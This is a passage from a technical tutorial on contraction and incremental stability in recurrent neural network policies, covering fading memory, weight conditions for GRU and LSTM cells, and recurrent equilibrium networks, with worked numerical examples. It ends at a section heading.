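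In the running example, G·L·ε = 0.2. Suppose that the cue still has to change the output by 0.1 after 200 steps. Then α^200 has to be at least 0.5, so α has to be at least 0.99654. At that rate, the bound on the effect of a corruption of the same size takes 865 steps to fall to the tolerance of 0.01. With these constants, guaranteed recovery takes about 4.3 times as long as the policy needs to remember the cue, however long that is.

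A more sensitive readout narrows the gap. If G is 1,000 times as large, a rate of 0.9627 is enough to remember the cue and guaranteed recovery falls to 261 steps, but a single false reading could at first move the output by as much as 200. Guaranteed recovery can never be shorter than the time the policy must remember the cue, because a corruption that looks like the cue affects the output for just as long. A delay line comes closest to this limit, since it returns the cue at full strength after exactly 200 steps and then drops it.

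Something other than the contraction rate must therefore distinguish cues from corruptions. If real cues are large and errors are small, a function applied before the network can set small observations to zero, which keeps most errors out of the hidden state. If the environment repeats the cue, the readout can require more evidence than one false reading provides.

The builder can also use different rates for different sensors. Suppose a camera feeds only units with a rate of 0.9 and a more reliable sensor for the cue feeds only units with a rate of 0.999, with no connections between the two groups. The network as a whole has a rate of 0.999, which in the example means 2,995 steps to recover. That rate overstates the recovery time for a false camera reading, which is only 29 steps because camera readings never reach the slow units.

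### What remains possible

Tasks that need only fading memory face no further barrier in principle. Monzani and Prati (2024), in *Universality conditions of unified classical and quantum reservoir computing*, define fading memory using a distance between two histories. They multiply the difference at each past time by a weight that falls to zero further back in time, and the distance is the largest result. A map from histories to outputs has fading memory if it is continuous in this distance, so a change in the remote past has to be very large to matter.

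For bounded inputs, they prove that a family of reservoir computers that meets the following conditions can approximate every such map as closely as desired. Each member must have fading memory, and for any two different histories, at least one member must give different outputs. The family must also include constant outputs and the sum and product of any two of its members. The proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which generalises the fact that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, and follows an approach that Boyd and Chua introduced in 1985.

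A similar result covers networks in which training adjusts every weight. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the networks of Revay and colleagues can approximate all contracting and Lipschitz nonlinear systems.

Universality does not guarantee a useful recovery time. Zhao and colleagues define long memory as an influence that falls like k^(−1−d) for an observation k steps back, with d between 0 and 0.5. If the observations are bounded, this still counts as fading memory because the influences have a finite sum. But if d = 0.4 and the observations lie between −1 and 1, ignoring everything older than k steps can cause an error of about k^(−0.4)/0.4, which stays above 0.01 until k is almost a million. A contracting network that matches this map to within 0.01 must therefore still respond to observations from hundreds of thousands of steps ago, including false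 ones.

For control, it is more useful to ask what information about the environment a contracting hidden state can carry. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a physical system whose state x follows a fixed law dx/dt = f(x) and determines the observations. The network runs in continuous time, and a gain κ multiplies the speed of its hidden state, so that any two hidden states receiving the same observations approach each other at least as fast as e^(−κt). If κ is more than twice the Lipschitz constant of f, there is a fixed map T from physical states to hidden states, and the hidden state converges to T(x(t)) whatever its initial value.

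They then prove that, for a large enough κ, different physical states always have different images under T, so a decoder can recover x from the hidden state. This requires that the current observation and its first ℓ time derivatives determine x, which is called differential observability. The hidden state needs at least p·(ℓ+1) entries, where p is the number of entries in an observation. Different observations must also affect the hidden state differently, and the network must satisfy a rank condition that excludes degenerate networks. Almost all networks satisfy the rank condition, and a builder can check it after training. For a drone whose camera gives its three-dimensional position, and whose motion depends only on position and velocity, ℓ is 1 and the hidden state needs at least six entries.

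The hidden state carries smoothed derivatives of the observation. In the linear case, the i-th derivative is scaled by κ^(−i), so the decoder must multiply it by κ^i, which also amplifies noise. Raising κ therefore speeds up forgetting but makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. After a disturbance ends, the bound on its effect shrinks like e^(−κt/2), but while it lasts, the bound is proportional to κ^ℓ. With ℓ = 3, doubling κ makes this bound eight times as large.

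Andrieu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simulated oscillator that has an unknown constant parameter. The network observes only the oscillator's position and has to estimate the parameter, for which ℓ is 3. For each decoder size, the error fell until κ reached about 2 and then rose.

Fading memory is a problem only for information that later observations no longer reveal. In the oscillator example, the parameter is fixed at the start, but a network that forgets exponentially can estimate it at any later time because the oscillator's motion keeps revealing it. The message on the corridor sign can also be treated as an extra entry of x that never changes, but no observation inside the corridor depends on that entry, so the observability condition fails.

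The theorem assumes a deterministic system without control inputs, so it does not directly cover an environment that responds to the policy's actions. The discrete-time version also requires observations at short enough intervals. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### A test for the task

A builder can test whether a task allows fading memory by looking for two histories that agree in their last k observations but require different actions now. The policy has to remember as far back as the largest k for which such a pair exists. For the drone this may be a few camera frames, since two histories with the same recent frames imply nearly the same position and velocity. For the robot it is the length of the corridor. If one button turns a lamp on and off and the robot can't see the lamp, there is no largest k, because one extra press at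 any time in the past changes the right action.

If there is no largest k, a contracting policy cannot do the task reliably, but the builder may be able to change the task. Software outside the network can store an instruction and add it to every observation. The environment can sometimes hold the information too. For example, a robot that moves to the left wall as soon as it sees a left sign doesn't have to remember the sign if it can see which wall it is following. In both cases, an error in the stored information can last indefinitely, and the network's contraction does not remove it. A latch has the same drawback, so it makes sense to use one only for a few bits that have to last, and to protect the observations that set them.

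If k has a maximum, the calculation for cues and corruptions gives the slowest forgetting that the task requires. In the 200-step corridor example, guaranteed recovery from a false sign takes 865 steps, or about 17 seconds at 50 actions per second. That may be acceptable for a robot that works all day, but the guarantee is useless in a 300-step episode.

In many tasks nobody can list the relevant pairs of histories by hand, but the builder can train an unconstrained policy and measure how its performance depends on the number of recent observations it receives. Miller and Hardt did this for language and music models and found that extending the window beyond a moderate length helped little, even though the networks were not contracting. Such a plateau can mean that the task doesn't need a longer memory or that the network never learned to use one. It is good evidence about the task only if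 the policy already performs well, including in the rare situations where an old observation should change what it does.

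## Constraining the weights of RNN, GRU and LSTM cells

Training has to produce a network that meets the contraction rate the task allows. For the plain tanh network, h(t+1) = tanh(W·h(t) + U·o(t)), the simplest procedure is to train as usual and correct W after every update. Any square matrix acts as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values, and the largest is its norm. After each gradient step, Miller and Hardt compute the singular values of W and clip them to stay below 1, leaving the rotations and reflections unchanged.

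The norm of W serves as the contraction rate because tanh never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so the builder sets the rate by choosing the clipping limit. The drawback is the computation needed to decompose the whole matrix at every update.

The limit on the norm is also stricter than necessary. The earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) has a norm of 2.06, so clipping at 0.9 would shrink its first row to about (0.22, 0.87). But a tanh network with the original matrix already contracts at a rate of 0.54 in the weighted norm. Rescaling the coordinates is allowed because tanh acts on each one separately. The limit also doesn't account for the flattening of tanh under strong inputs. A limit on the spectral radius, however, is too loose, as the two-unit network of Yildiz and colleagues showed.

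### How gates enter the condition

In a GRU or an LSTM, the factor that multiplies the old hidden state depends on that state. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the observation and the hidden state with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The network then multiplies another vector by the gate, entry by entry. If a gate z multiplies the hidden state h, a second copy in state h′ has a different gate z′, and the products differ by

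z·h − z′·h′ = z·(h − h′) + (z − z′)·h′

The first term is smaller than the original difference, since z is below 1. The second term can cancel this reduction, and it grows with the size of h′. A condition therefore has to limit how far the gates open, how strongly they react to the hidden state, and how large that state can become.

Bonassi and colleagues derive such a condition for GRUs. A GRU computes

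h(t+1) = z·h(t) + (1 − z)·q,  q = tanh(W_q·(r·h(t)) + U_q·o(t) + b_q)

The update gate z decides how much of the old state remains. The candidate q is the proposed new content, and the reset gate r decides how much of the old state enters it. Let Z, R and Q be upper limits on the entries of z, r and |q|. To find Z, the builder adds up the absolute weights and bias in each row of the update gate, takes the largest total and applies σ. This assumes that the observations lie between −1 and 1 and that the hidden state starts in the same range. The GRU is then incrementally input-to-state stable if

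‖W_q‖·(R + ¼‖W_r‖) + ¼·‖W_z‖·(1 + Q)/(1 − Z) < 1

where ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The factors of ¼ come from the sigmoid, whose slope is at most ¼.

The first term limits how strongly a difference in the old state can return through the candidate. The second term limits the update gate. If the gates of two copies differ, the copies mix the old state and the candidate in different proportions, and the old state and the candidate can be as far apart as 1 + Q. The division by 1 − Z is needed because each step replaces only a fraction 1 − z of the state, and the difference can shrink only in that fraction. With Z = 0.9 and Q close to 1, ‖W_z‖ has to stay below about 0.2 even if the candidate does not depend on the old state. With Z = 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.02.

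A network can meet the condition and still contract too slowly to be useful. If the left side of the condition equals S, the proof gives a contraction rate of 1 − (1 − Z)·(1 − S). Bonassi and colleagues aim for S below 0.95 in their training. With S = 0.95 and Z = 0.9, the rate is 0.995, and recovery in the running example takes 598 steps.

### What the forget gate costs an LSTM

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) carries two vectors, a cell state c and an output h, which together make up its hidden state:

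c(t+1) = f·c(t) + i·q,  h(t+1) = p·tanh(c(t+1))

The forget gate f controls how much of the cell state remains, the input gate i how much of the candidate q is added, and the output gate p how much of the result the cell outputs. The three gates and the candidate are all functions of the previous output h(t) and the observation.

An LSTM carries its cell state forward without squashing it, so only the forget gate keeps it bounded. If no entry of f exceeds F < 1, each step keeps at most a fraction F of the cell state and adds at most 1, so no entry of c grows beyond 1/(1 − F). The forget gate also limits how large the other weights can be, because it removes at least a fraction 1 − F of any difference in the cell state, and everything that feeds differences back in must add up to less than that.

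Miller and Hardt divide this room into four equal parts. Their condition, again in terms of row sums, is

‖W_f‖ < (1 − F)²,  ‖W_i‖ and ‖W_p‖ < 1 − F,  ‖W_q‖ ≤ (1 − F)/4

The limit on the forget gate's recurrent weights contains (1 − F)² because the gate multiplies the cell state. One factor of 1 − F is the margin left for contraction, and the other offsets a cell state that can be as large as 1/(1 − F). At F = 0.99, the row sums of W_f must stay below 0.0001. Under this condition, a cell can therefore keep information for hundreds of steps only if its forget gate depends almost entirely on the observations.

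To enforce the condition, Miller and Hardt clip the inputs to between −0.75 and 0.75 and scale down the rows of the forget gate until F is below 0.64. They scale the rows of the other recurrent matrices to at most 0.36 for the input and output gates and 0.091 for the candidate. This takes a few lines of code and no matrix decomposition. But by the inequalities in their proof, a network at all of these limits has a guaranteed rate of only about 0.997. Its forget gate alone would erase 99% of a cell's content within 11 steps. The rate applies to the largest entry of the difference, and in Euclidean distance contraction may begin only after several steps. Miller and Hardt call the conditions "fairly restrictive".

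A tighter condition comes from Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*. They train LSTMs as models of physical systems, not as policies, but the condition concerns only the weights and the range of the inputs. Instead of combining c and h in one distance, they follow the two differences separately. Let F, I, P and Q be the upper limits on the three gates and the candidate. The cell state then stays below C = I·Q/(1 − F), which is smaller than 1/(1 − F). If two copies receive the same observations and differ by Δc and Δh, their next differences are at most

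Δc⁺ ≤ F·Δc + s·Δh

Δh⁺ ≤ P·Δc⁺ + ¼·tanh(C)·‖W_p‖·Δh

with s = ¼·‖W_f‖·C + I·‖W_q‖ + ¼·‖W_i‖·Q

The norms are now ordinary matrix norms. A difference in h reaches the cell through the forget gate, the candidate and the input gate, which correspond to the three parts of s. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives a 2×2 matrix with rows (F, s) and (P·F, P·s + ¼·tanh(C)·‖W_p‖). If its spectral radius is below 1, repeated multiplication shrinks both differences to zero, and the LSTM is incrementally input-to-state stable.

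Terzi and colleagues trained a seven-unit LSTM on a simulation of acid-alkali neutralisation. Its limits were F = 0.82, I = 0.51, P = 0.61 and Q = 0.93, and the matrix had a spectral radius of 0.95, so differences halve about every 14 steps in the long run. The norm of W_q was 0.4, so at least one of its rows adds up to 0.15 or more, whereas Miller and Hardt would allow only 0.045 with F = 0.82. But the recurrent norms of all three gates were just 0.01, so the trained network met the condition with gates that hardly depended on its own state.

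Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks*, prove that in a network with several layers, it is enough for each layer to pass the same test. The outputs of one layer lie between −1 and 1, so they are valid inputs for the next. Bonassi and colleagues trained a two-layer network this way to model the pressures in a real electronically controlled brake. Depth slows recovery because the second layer keeps receiving the first layer's error while that error fades.

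A builder who looks up these conditions should check that they concern *incremental* stability. *LSTM Neural Networks* (Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a pair of inequalities for ordinary input-to-state stability, which bounds the hidden state but does not make two hidden states converge.

### Shrinking the range of the hidden state

The limits F, I, P and Q are calculated assuming that entries of h can be as large as 1. Yoshihara and colleagues point out that the same calculation gives a limit C on the cell state, so no entry of h can exceed P·tanh(C), which is below 1. With this smaller range for h, the gates cannot open as far, which lowers C and shrinks the range of h again. Yoshihara and colleagues prove that each round of repeating the calculation gives a smaller invariant set (a range that the hidden state never leaves once inside) and never raises the spectral radius. The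 condition at round 0 is essentially that of Terzi and colleagues. The hidden state has to start inside the smaller set, which is always true for an LSTM that starts at zero.

A one-unit LSTM can be worked by hand. Suppose the input and output gates are fixed at 0.5, the forget gate is σ(h + 0.2), and the candidate is tanh(o + 0.2h), where the observation o lies between −1 and 1. This cell fails Miller and Hardt's condition because W_f is 1 and (1 − F)² is always less than 1. In the 2×2 matrix, s = C/4 + 0.1. The second row is half the first because the output gate is fixed at 0.5, so the spectral radius is F + s/2.

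With the bound |h| ≤ 1, F = σ(1.2) = 0.769 and Q = tanh(1.2) = 0.834. This gives C = 0.5 · 0.834/0.231 = 1.80, s = 0.55 and a spectral radius of 1.04, so the cell fails. But |h| cannot exceed 0.5·tanh(1.80) = 0.473, and repeating the calculation with this tighter bound gives a spectral radius of 0.86, which is below 1.

| Round | Largest \|h\| assumed | Forget gate limit F | Cell state limit C | Spectral radius |
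|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.769 | 1.80 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.473 | 0.662 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.649 | 1.13 | 0.84 |
| Limit of many rounds | 0.404 | 0.647 | 1.12 | 0.837 |

The weights never changed. The cell was incrementally stable all along, and the first calculation was too crude to prove it.

The same quantities give a bound on the recovery time. Yoshihara and colleagues take the largest possible distance between two hidden states in the invariant set, multiply it by an overshoot factor and then by the spectral radius at each step, and count the steps until the output difference must be within the tolerance. In the one-unit cell, c lies within ±1.12 and h within ±0.404, so the largest distance is 2.39, and the overshoot factor is about 1.002. If the output is h and the tolerance is 0.01, the bound is 31 steps, but two copies that start at opposite corners of this range and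 receive zeros as input agree to within 0.01 after 10 steps.

This bound holds for every perturbation that keeps the observation within the assumed range. A false reading far outside that range could push the cell state beyond C, so the builder should clip observations before they reach the network.

For multilayer networks, the bound also accounts for the delay that depth causes. With two layers, the first layer's contribution has an extra factor of t + 1 after t steps. If both layers have a spectral radius of 0.95, the product (t + 1)·0.95^t rises to about 7.5 near step 19 before falling.

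### Training for a chosen recovery time

To obtain a fast-forgetting LSTM, Yoshihara and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. For each layer, with spectral radius ρ, the penalty is

λ · max(ρ − 1 + ε, 0)

The penalty is zero once the spectral radius ρ is at most 1 − ε, so a larger ε requires faster forgetting. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to prediction error. The paper uses values of ε up to 0.5. With a larger ε, the penalty could never reach zero, because ρ is never below F, the paper's limit on the forget gate, and F is never below σ(0) = 0.5.

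The first experiment tested the bound on 20 single-unit LSTMs with random weights. Each network received a constant input of 0.5, except for a single reading of 1. Refining the invariant set 20 times reduced the spectral radius by 32% on average, and all 20 networks then satisfied the condition. The predicted recovery times also moved closer to the measured ones.

The second experiment used a 22-unit LSTM that predicts the water levels in two connected tanks from the pump's input and noisy level readings. The researchers trained networks with ε between 0.1 and 0.5 and then briefly made both level readings too high. As ε increased, recovery generally became faster and prediction error rose. Refining the invariant set helped much less than it had with the one-unit networks.

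In a further comparison with ε = 0.05, the penalised network recovered from a false rise of 1 in the level readings about 25 times as fast as an unconstrained one. It also recovered faster than networks trained on data with random false pulses. Its average prediction error on clean test data was 0.010, compared with 0.007 for the unconstrained network. Its spectral radius was 0.948, and its guaranteed recovery time was conservative, at about 22 times the measured one. The unconstrained network also recovered, but its spectral radius was 1.5 × 10¹¹, so the method could not guarantee a finite recovery time.

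The values can be this large because the condition divides by 1 − F. If the absolute weights in one row of the forget gate add up to 25, F is within 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ of 1, and the limit on the cell state can reach 7 × 10¹⁰. The calculation assumes that every input to the gate takes its worst value at once and keeps it forever, which real data may never come close to. Miller and Hardt found that LSTM language models that failed their condition still contracted over stretches of about 80 to 100 steps when the inputs came from the data, even for the worst pairs of hidden states they could find.

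While the readings were wrong by 1, the penalised network's largest output error was 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the unconstrained network. This is probably because a network that forgets quickly relies more on the latest readings, including false ones. The penalty acts on the contraction rate but does not restrict L, the sensitivity to observations. If a brief large error is as dangerous as a long small one, the builder also has to limit L or the gain.

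Yoshihara and colleagues warn that the more a task depends on long-term memory, the looser the method's recovery estimates will probably be and the more accuracy it will probably lose. The formulas make this plausible, since remembering for longer requires a forget gate closer to 1, which raises the limit on the cell state and tightens the constraint on every other recurrent weight. They also caution that the method can be counterproductive for a system that is itself unstable.

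### Projection, penalty or a check after training

Projection corrects the weights after every update, so even if a run crashes or reaches its time limit, the last corrected weights satisfy the condition and keep its guarantee. This requires a condition that is easy to restore, for example by clipping singular values or scaling rows. The condition of Terzi and colleagues has no equally simple correction, because its limit on each matrix depends on all the others.

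A penalty works with any condition that the training software can differentiate, but it does not guarantee that the trained network satisfies the condition. The condition may be badly violated early in training, and a small violation may remain later if it improves the fit. Terzi and colleagues stop training when the prediction error on validation data stops improving, whether or not the condition holds, although it did hold in their final network. Bonassi and colleagues use a safer rule for their GRU and stop only when every layer satisfies the condition and the validation error has stopped falling. Their constrained network needed 640 passes through the data, compared with 383 for an unconstrained one, and fitted the test data almost as well.

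Checking the condition only after training requires no change to training, but an ordinary network will rarely pass. The left side of the GRU condition has to be below 1, and in Bonassi and colleagues' unconstrained network it exceeded 3,000. A network that fails the check may still forget perturbations, but this condition cannot prove that it does.

Combining the penalty with regular checks makes sense because the condition depends only on the weights and the observation range. The builder can evaluate it at every checkpoint without any data and keep the best network that passes. If none has passed when training stops, multiplying all recurrent matrices by a small enough factor always produces one that does, because with recurrent weights of zero, the LSTM's spectral radius is F, which is below 1, and the left side of the GRU condition is zero. But the shrunken network may predict poorly,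 and if F is nearly 1, its guaranteed recovery may still be too slow to be useful. Recurrent equilibrium networks avoid the choice between these methods because their parameterization satisfies the contraction condition at every step of training.

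## Recurrent equilibrium networks: contraction for every parameter value

Training a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) adjusts free parameters, which a fixed formula turns into the network's weights. Revay and colleagues designed this formula, which they call a direct parameterization, so that every choice of free parameters gives a contracting network. Gradient descent therefore needs no projection or penalty to keep the network contracting. *BoBDeLaN* points out that the guarantee also holds if the optimizer doesn't converge.

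### A linear system in feedback with neurons

With h for the hidden state, o for the observation and a for the action, a REN computes

v(t) = C1·h(t) + D11·w(t) + D12·o(t) + b_v

w(t) = σ(v(t))

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B1·w(t) + B2·o(t) + b_h

a(t) = C2·h(t) + D21·w(t) + D22·o(t) + b_a

The vectors v and w hold the inputs and outputs of the neurons, and the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. Everything else is linear except for the constant biases b. The contraction proof assumes nothing about σ except that its slope always lies between 0 and 1, which is true of tanh, the sigmoid, and ReLU.

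The unusual term is D11·w(t), which lets neurons take one another's outputs as inputs within the same time step. If the weights of a deep feedforward network are placed just below the diagonal of D11, the REN evaluates all its layers in one step. Because of this term, w appears on both sides of its own equation, which may have several solutions or none. For a single ReLU neuron, the equation w = max(0, 2w + b) has two solutions, 0 and 1, when b = −1, and none when b = 1.

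There is always exactly one solution if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

2Λ − Λ·D11 − D11ᵀ·Λ

positive definite. (A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if zᵀMz is above zero for every nonzero vector z.) For a single neuron, this means that D11 is below 1. The right side of the equation then rises more slowly than w, so the two sides meet exactly once. Strong negative feedback, such as D11 = −50, is allowed.

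In an acyclic REN, D11 has nonzero entries only below its diagonal. The first neuron then depends only on h and o, the second can also depend on the first, and so on, so a single pass through the neurons gives w exactly. A full D11 requires an iterative solver at every time step. Revay and colleagues used the Peaceman–Rachford algorithm, and a second solver for the gradients during training. The extra connections did not improve accuracy in their tests on aircraft vibrations, where the acyclic network had an error of 16.2% and the full one 16.8%. *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl* (Barbara, Revay and colleagues, 2023), a software package for these networks, implements only the acyclic version.

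### Why the network contracts

Suppose that two copies of a REN receive the same observations, and let Δh, Δv and Δw be the differences between their hidden states, neuron inputs and neuron outputs. The observations and biases cancel, which leaves

Δh(t+1) = A·Δh + B1·Δw,  Δv = C1·Δh + D11·Δw

Only the relation between Δv and Δw is nonlinear. Because the slope of σ is between 0 and 1, each neuron's Δw lies between 0 and its Δv, so Δw·(Δv − Δw) is never negative. Multiplying by a positive number λ for each neuron and adding up gives

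Γ = 2·Σ λᵢ·Δwᵢ·(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0

Let V = Δhᵀ·P·Δh, where P is positive definite. This is the squared distance between the hidden states in a weighted norm. The proof aims for

V(t+1) ≤ α²·V(t) − Γ

Since Γ is never negative, V then shrinks by a factor of at least α² at every step, and the distance √V by a factor of α. Substituting the equations for Δh(t+1) and Δv turns this into a condition on the weights alone. For all vectors Δh and Δw that are not both zero,

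α²·Δhᵀ·P·Δh − (A·Δh + B1·Δw)ᵀ·P·(A·Δh + B1·Δw) − 2·Δwᵀ·Λ·(C1·Δh + D11·Δw − Δw) > 0

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the numbers λ. The activation function no longer appears. The left side is a quadratic expression, so a computer can check the condition by testing whether one matrix is positive definite.

The condition also guarantees that the implicit layer has a unique solution, since setting Δh to zero gives the earlier requirement on D11. Manchester and colleagues show that if the same h and o allowed two different values of w, the slope limits would make Δwᵀ·Λ·(D11·Δw − Δw) at least zero, contradicting the requirement on D11, which makes it negative.

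The overshoot is K = √(p_max/p_min), where p_max and p_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P.

### From a free matrix to the weights

Training directly under this condition is hard because the condition multiplies unknowns together, as in Aᵀ·P·A. The set of suitable weights is also not convex, so the average of two contracting matrices may not contract. The earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) contracts, and so does the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). But Manchester and colleagues point out that the average of these two has an eigenvalue of 1.25, so some differences grow by a quarter at every step.

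Revay and colleagues remove the products by multiplying the equation for h(t+1) by an invertible matrix E and the equation for v(t) by Λ. This leaves the network unchanged, but the unknowns become E·A, E·B1, Λ·C1 and Λ·D11. They also introduce a positive definite matrix S, with P = Eᵀ·S⁻¹·E. The network contracts if a 3×3 block matrix H is positive definite. Each unknown appears linearly in H.

A positive definite matrix is easy to produce. The builder takes any square matrix X and a small positive number ε and computes

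H = Xᵀ·X + ε·I

where I is the identity matrix. For any nonzero vector z, zᵀHz = |Xz|² + ε·|z|², which is always positive. The blocks of H then determine the weights. The simplest case has one hidden-state entry and one neuron. Suppose that the free parameters give an H with rows (1.5, −0.3, 0.5), (−0.3, 2, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.4, 1), and set α = 1, which asks only for some rate below 1.

| Block of H | What it has to equal | Value in the example | Result |
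|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3, column 3 | S | 1 | S = 1 |
| Row 1, column 1 | E + Eᵀ − S/α² | 1.5 | E = (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25 |
| Row 3, column 1 | E·A | 0.5 | A = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 |
| Row 3, column 2 | E·B1 | 0.4 | B1 = 0.4/1.25 = 0.32 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 2Λ − Λ·D11 − D11ᵀ·Λ | 2 | Λ = 1, D11 = 0 |
| Row 2, column 1 | −Λ·C1 | −0.3 | C1 = 0.3 |

A change in h reaches the next hidden state through A and through the neuron, which multiplies it by C1, the slope of σ, and B1. Together, the two paths multiply the change by 0.4 + 0.32 · 0.3 · slope, which lies between 0.4 and 0.496 for every observation and hidden state. If the hidden states of two copies differ by 1, the difference therefore falls below 0.01 within seven steps.

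The general condition gives nearly the same answer. Here P = 1.25² = 1.5625, and at α = 1 the left side of the condition is 1.3125·Δh² − Δh·Δw + 1.84·Δw², which is positive unless both differences are zero. With the same P and Λ, the condition still holds at α = 0.497. The builder only asked for a rate below 1, so the actual rate is worth calculating after training. For fixed weights, finding P and Λ is a convex problem, and the builder can repeat the search with smaller values of α until no P and Λ satisfy the condition.

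The case where the neuron is disconnected shows why no choice of X can produce an unstable network. Since H is positive definite, |E·A| must be less than √(H11·S), where H11 is the top-left entry of H. E is the average of H11 and S/α², and the average of two positive numbers is never below the square root of their product, so E is at least √(H11·S)/α. Dividing the first bound by the second gives |A| < α. If training makes E·A larger, H11 or S has to grow as well, and E grows with them.

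With several hidden-state entries, E has an additional free part. The builder can add Y − Yᵀ to H11 + S/α² before halving, for any square matrix Y, because this term cancels in E + Eᵀ. With n hidden-state entries and q neurons, the blocks have sizes n, q and n. (Revay and colleagues' text gives them as n, n and q, which does not fit their formulas.)

With several neurons, the centre block also determines the weights between them. In an acyclic REN, Λ is half the block's diagonal, and Λ·D11 is the part below the diagonal with its sign reversed. For example, if the centre block has rows (2, −0.6) and (−0.6, 2), Λ is the identity matrix and the first neuron's output enters the second with a weight of 0.6.

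The network needs D11 because without it the centre block would equal 2Λ and have to be diagonal, which XᵀX usually isn't. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, had studied the same network without D11. They kept the weights valid by adding a penalty that grows without limit near the edge of the allowed set, and by shortening any training step that would leave it. Each pass through the data took twice as long as for an LSTM.

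The direct parameterization has redundant parameters and slows training. A REN with 75 hidden-state entries and 150 neurons needs a 300-by-300 matrix X, whose 90,000 entries determine only about 39,000 weights in A, B1, C1 and an acyclic D11. Many choices of X therefore give the same network. Barbara and colleagues report that converting the parameters to weights, which includes a matrix inverse, is the main bottleneck in training. They recommend converting once per update in reinforcement learning and reusing the weights, because a policy usually takes many actions between updates. Newer designs reduce the computation needed for the conversion. A deployed policy needs only the final weights, so it doesn't require the conversion.

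Because every X is valid, a random X gives a contracting network. Revay and colleagues suggest using these random networks for reservoir computing, which fits the readout to data by ordinary least squares.

*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) gives a direct parameterization for another class of recurrent networks, firing-rate networks, which run in continuous time and have a single recurrent matrix W. With one neuron, the formula becomes W = 2·√(1−c)·s·y − y², where y is positive, s lies between −1 and 1, and c is the required contraction rate. Completing the square shows that W cannot exceed 1 − c, which is the limit for contraction at that rate. Conversely, every W that satisfies the paper's contraction condition has this form.

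### Prescribing a contraction rate

The builder can require faster forgetting by lowering α in the formula for E. In the scalar example with α = 0.5, E rises from 1.25 to (1.5 + 4)/2 = 2.75. The factor from one hidden state to the next then lies between 0.18 and 0.23, well below the limit of 0.5. Training can adjust X to use more of the allowed range.

The two versions of the paper define this parameter differently. In the first version, from 2021, Revay and colleagues divide S by α, so α is the contraction rate of the squared distance, and setting it to 0.9 guarantees a rate of only about 0.95 for the distance. In the later journal version, they divide S by α², so α is the rate for the distance itself, and setting it to 0.9 guarantees a rate of 0.9.

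A network with a one-entry state and no neurons confirms the difference. Let S = 0.81, H11 = 1 and E·A = 0.899, which makes H positive definite. With a parameter of 0.81, the first version gives E = (1 + 0.81/0.81)/2 = 1 and A = 0.899, so differences between states are multiplied by 0.899 per step, which exceeds the limit of 0.81. The later version gives E ≈ 1.117 and A ≈ 0.805, just within the limit. Anyone using existing code should check which power of α divides S.

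Prescribing α does not limit the overshoot K. The builder can compute P = Eᵀ·S⁻¹·E from the trained parameters and include K in the recovery bound, or prescribe a Lipschitz bound as well.

### Prescribing a Lipschitz bound

The contraction condition places no restriction on B2, C2, D12, D21 or D22, which connect the network to its observations and actions. Training can therefore make the incremental l2 gain very large. To fix the gain at no more than γ, Revay and colleagues compare two copies whose observations differ by Δo and whose actions differ by Δa, and require

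V(t+1) ≤ α²·V(t) − Γ + γ·|Δo|² − |Δa|²/γ

V is never negative, and it starts at zero if both copies start in the same hidden state. Summing the inequality over all steps then shows that the sum of |Δa|² is at most γ² times the sum of |Δo|², which is the required bound.

The direct parameterization needs only a small change. When observations have no direct path to the action (D22 = 0), the builder chooses any values for E·B2, Λ·D12, C2 and D21, and adds the following to XᵀX + εI before reading off the blocks:

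(U·Uᵀ + Z·Zᵀ)/γ

Here U stacks a zero block, −Λ·D12 and E·B2, and Z stacks C2ᵀ, D21ᵀ and a zero block. Strong connections to observations or actions therefore enlarge H, which increases E and Λ and reduces the actual weights.

In the scalar example, let E·B2 = 1 and C2 = 1, with D12 and D21 at zero and α = 1. Prescribing a gain bound γ adds 1/γ to the first and last diagonal entries of H, so E = 1.25 + 1/γ. Without a prescribed bound, B2 is 0.8 and the gain is at most 0.8/(1 − 0.496) = 1.59. With γ = 1, B2 falls to 0.44 and the gain is at most 0.61. With γ = 0.1, B2 is 0.089 and the gain is at most 0.094, close to the prescribed bound of 0.1.

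If the action also depends directly on the current observation, D22 must satisfy the bound too. Revay and colleagues write D22 as γ·N and construct N from free parameters so that its norm stays below 1. When N is a single number, it equals (1 − m)/(1 + m), where m can be any positive number.

Prescribing α and γ together removes the overshoot from the bound on the actions. Suppose that a single observation is wrong by ε. On the next step, V is at most γ·ε², and from then on it shrinks by at least α² per step. Once the observations agree again, the inequality also limits |Δa|² to γ·α²·V. Combining these limits, the action error k steps after the false observation is at most

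γ·ε·α^k

With α = 0.9, γ = 2 and ε = 1, the error is guaranteed to stay below 0.01 from step 51 onward. The builder doesn't need to know L, G or K. If every observation is wrong by up to ε, the action error at each step is at most γ·ε/√(1 − α²) by the same argument, or about 4.6 in this example. The chosen α and γ must still allow the network to do the task. The 1,000-step delay line, for instance, needs a γ of about 23,000 at α = 0.99.

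Sensor noise often changes quickly, while the useful signal changes slowly. Revay and colleagues show that placing fixed linear filters before and after the network gives a bound that varies with frequency, so the policy can respond strongly to slow changes and weakly to fast ones. However, the filters have memory, which counts toward the recovery time. The same construction can enforce incremental passivity, a property that roboticists use to keep physical contact with the environment stable.

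### What the class contains

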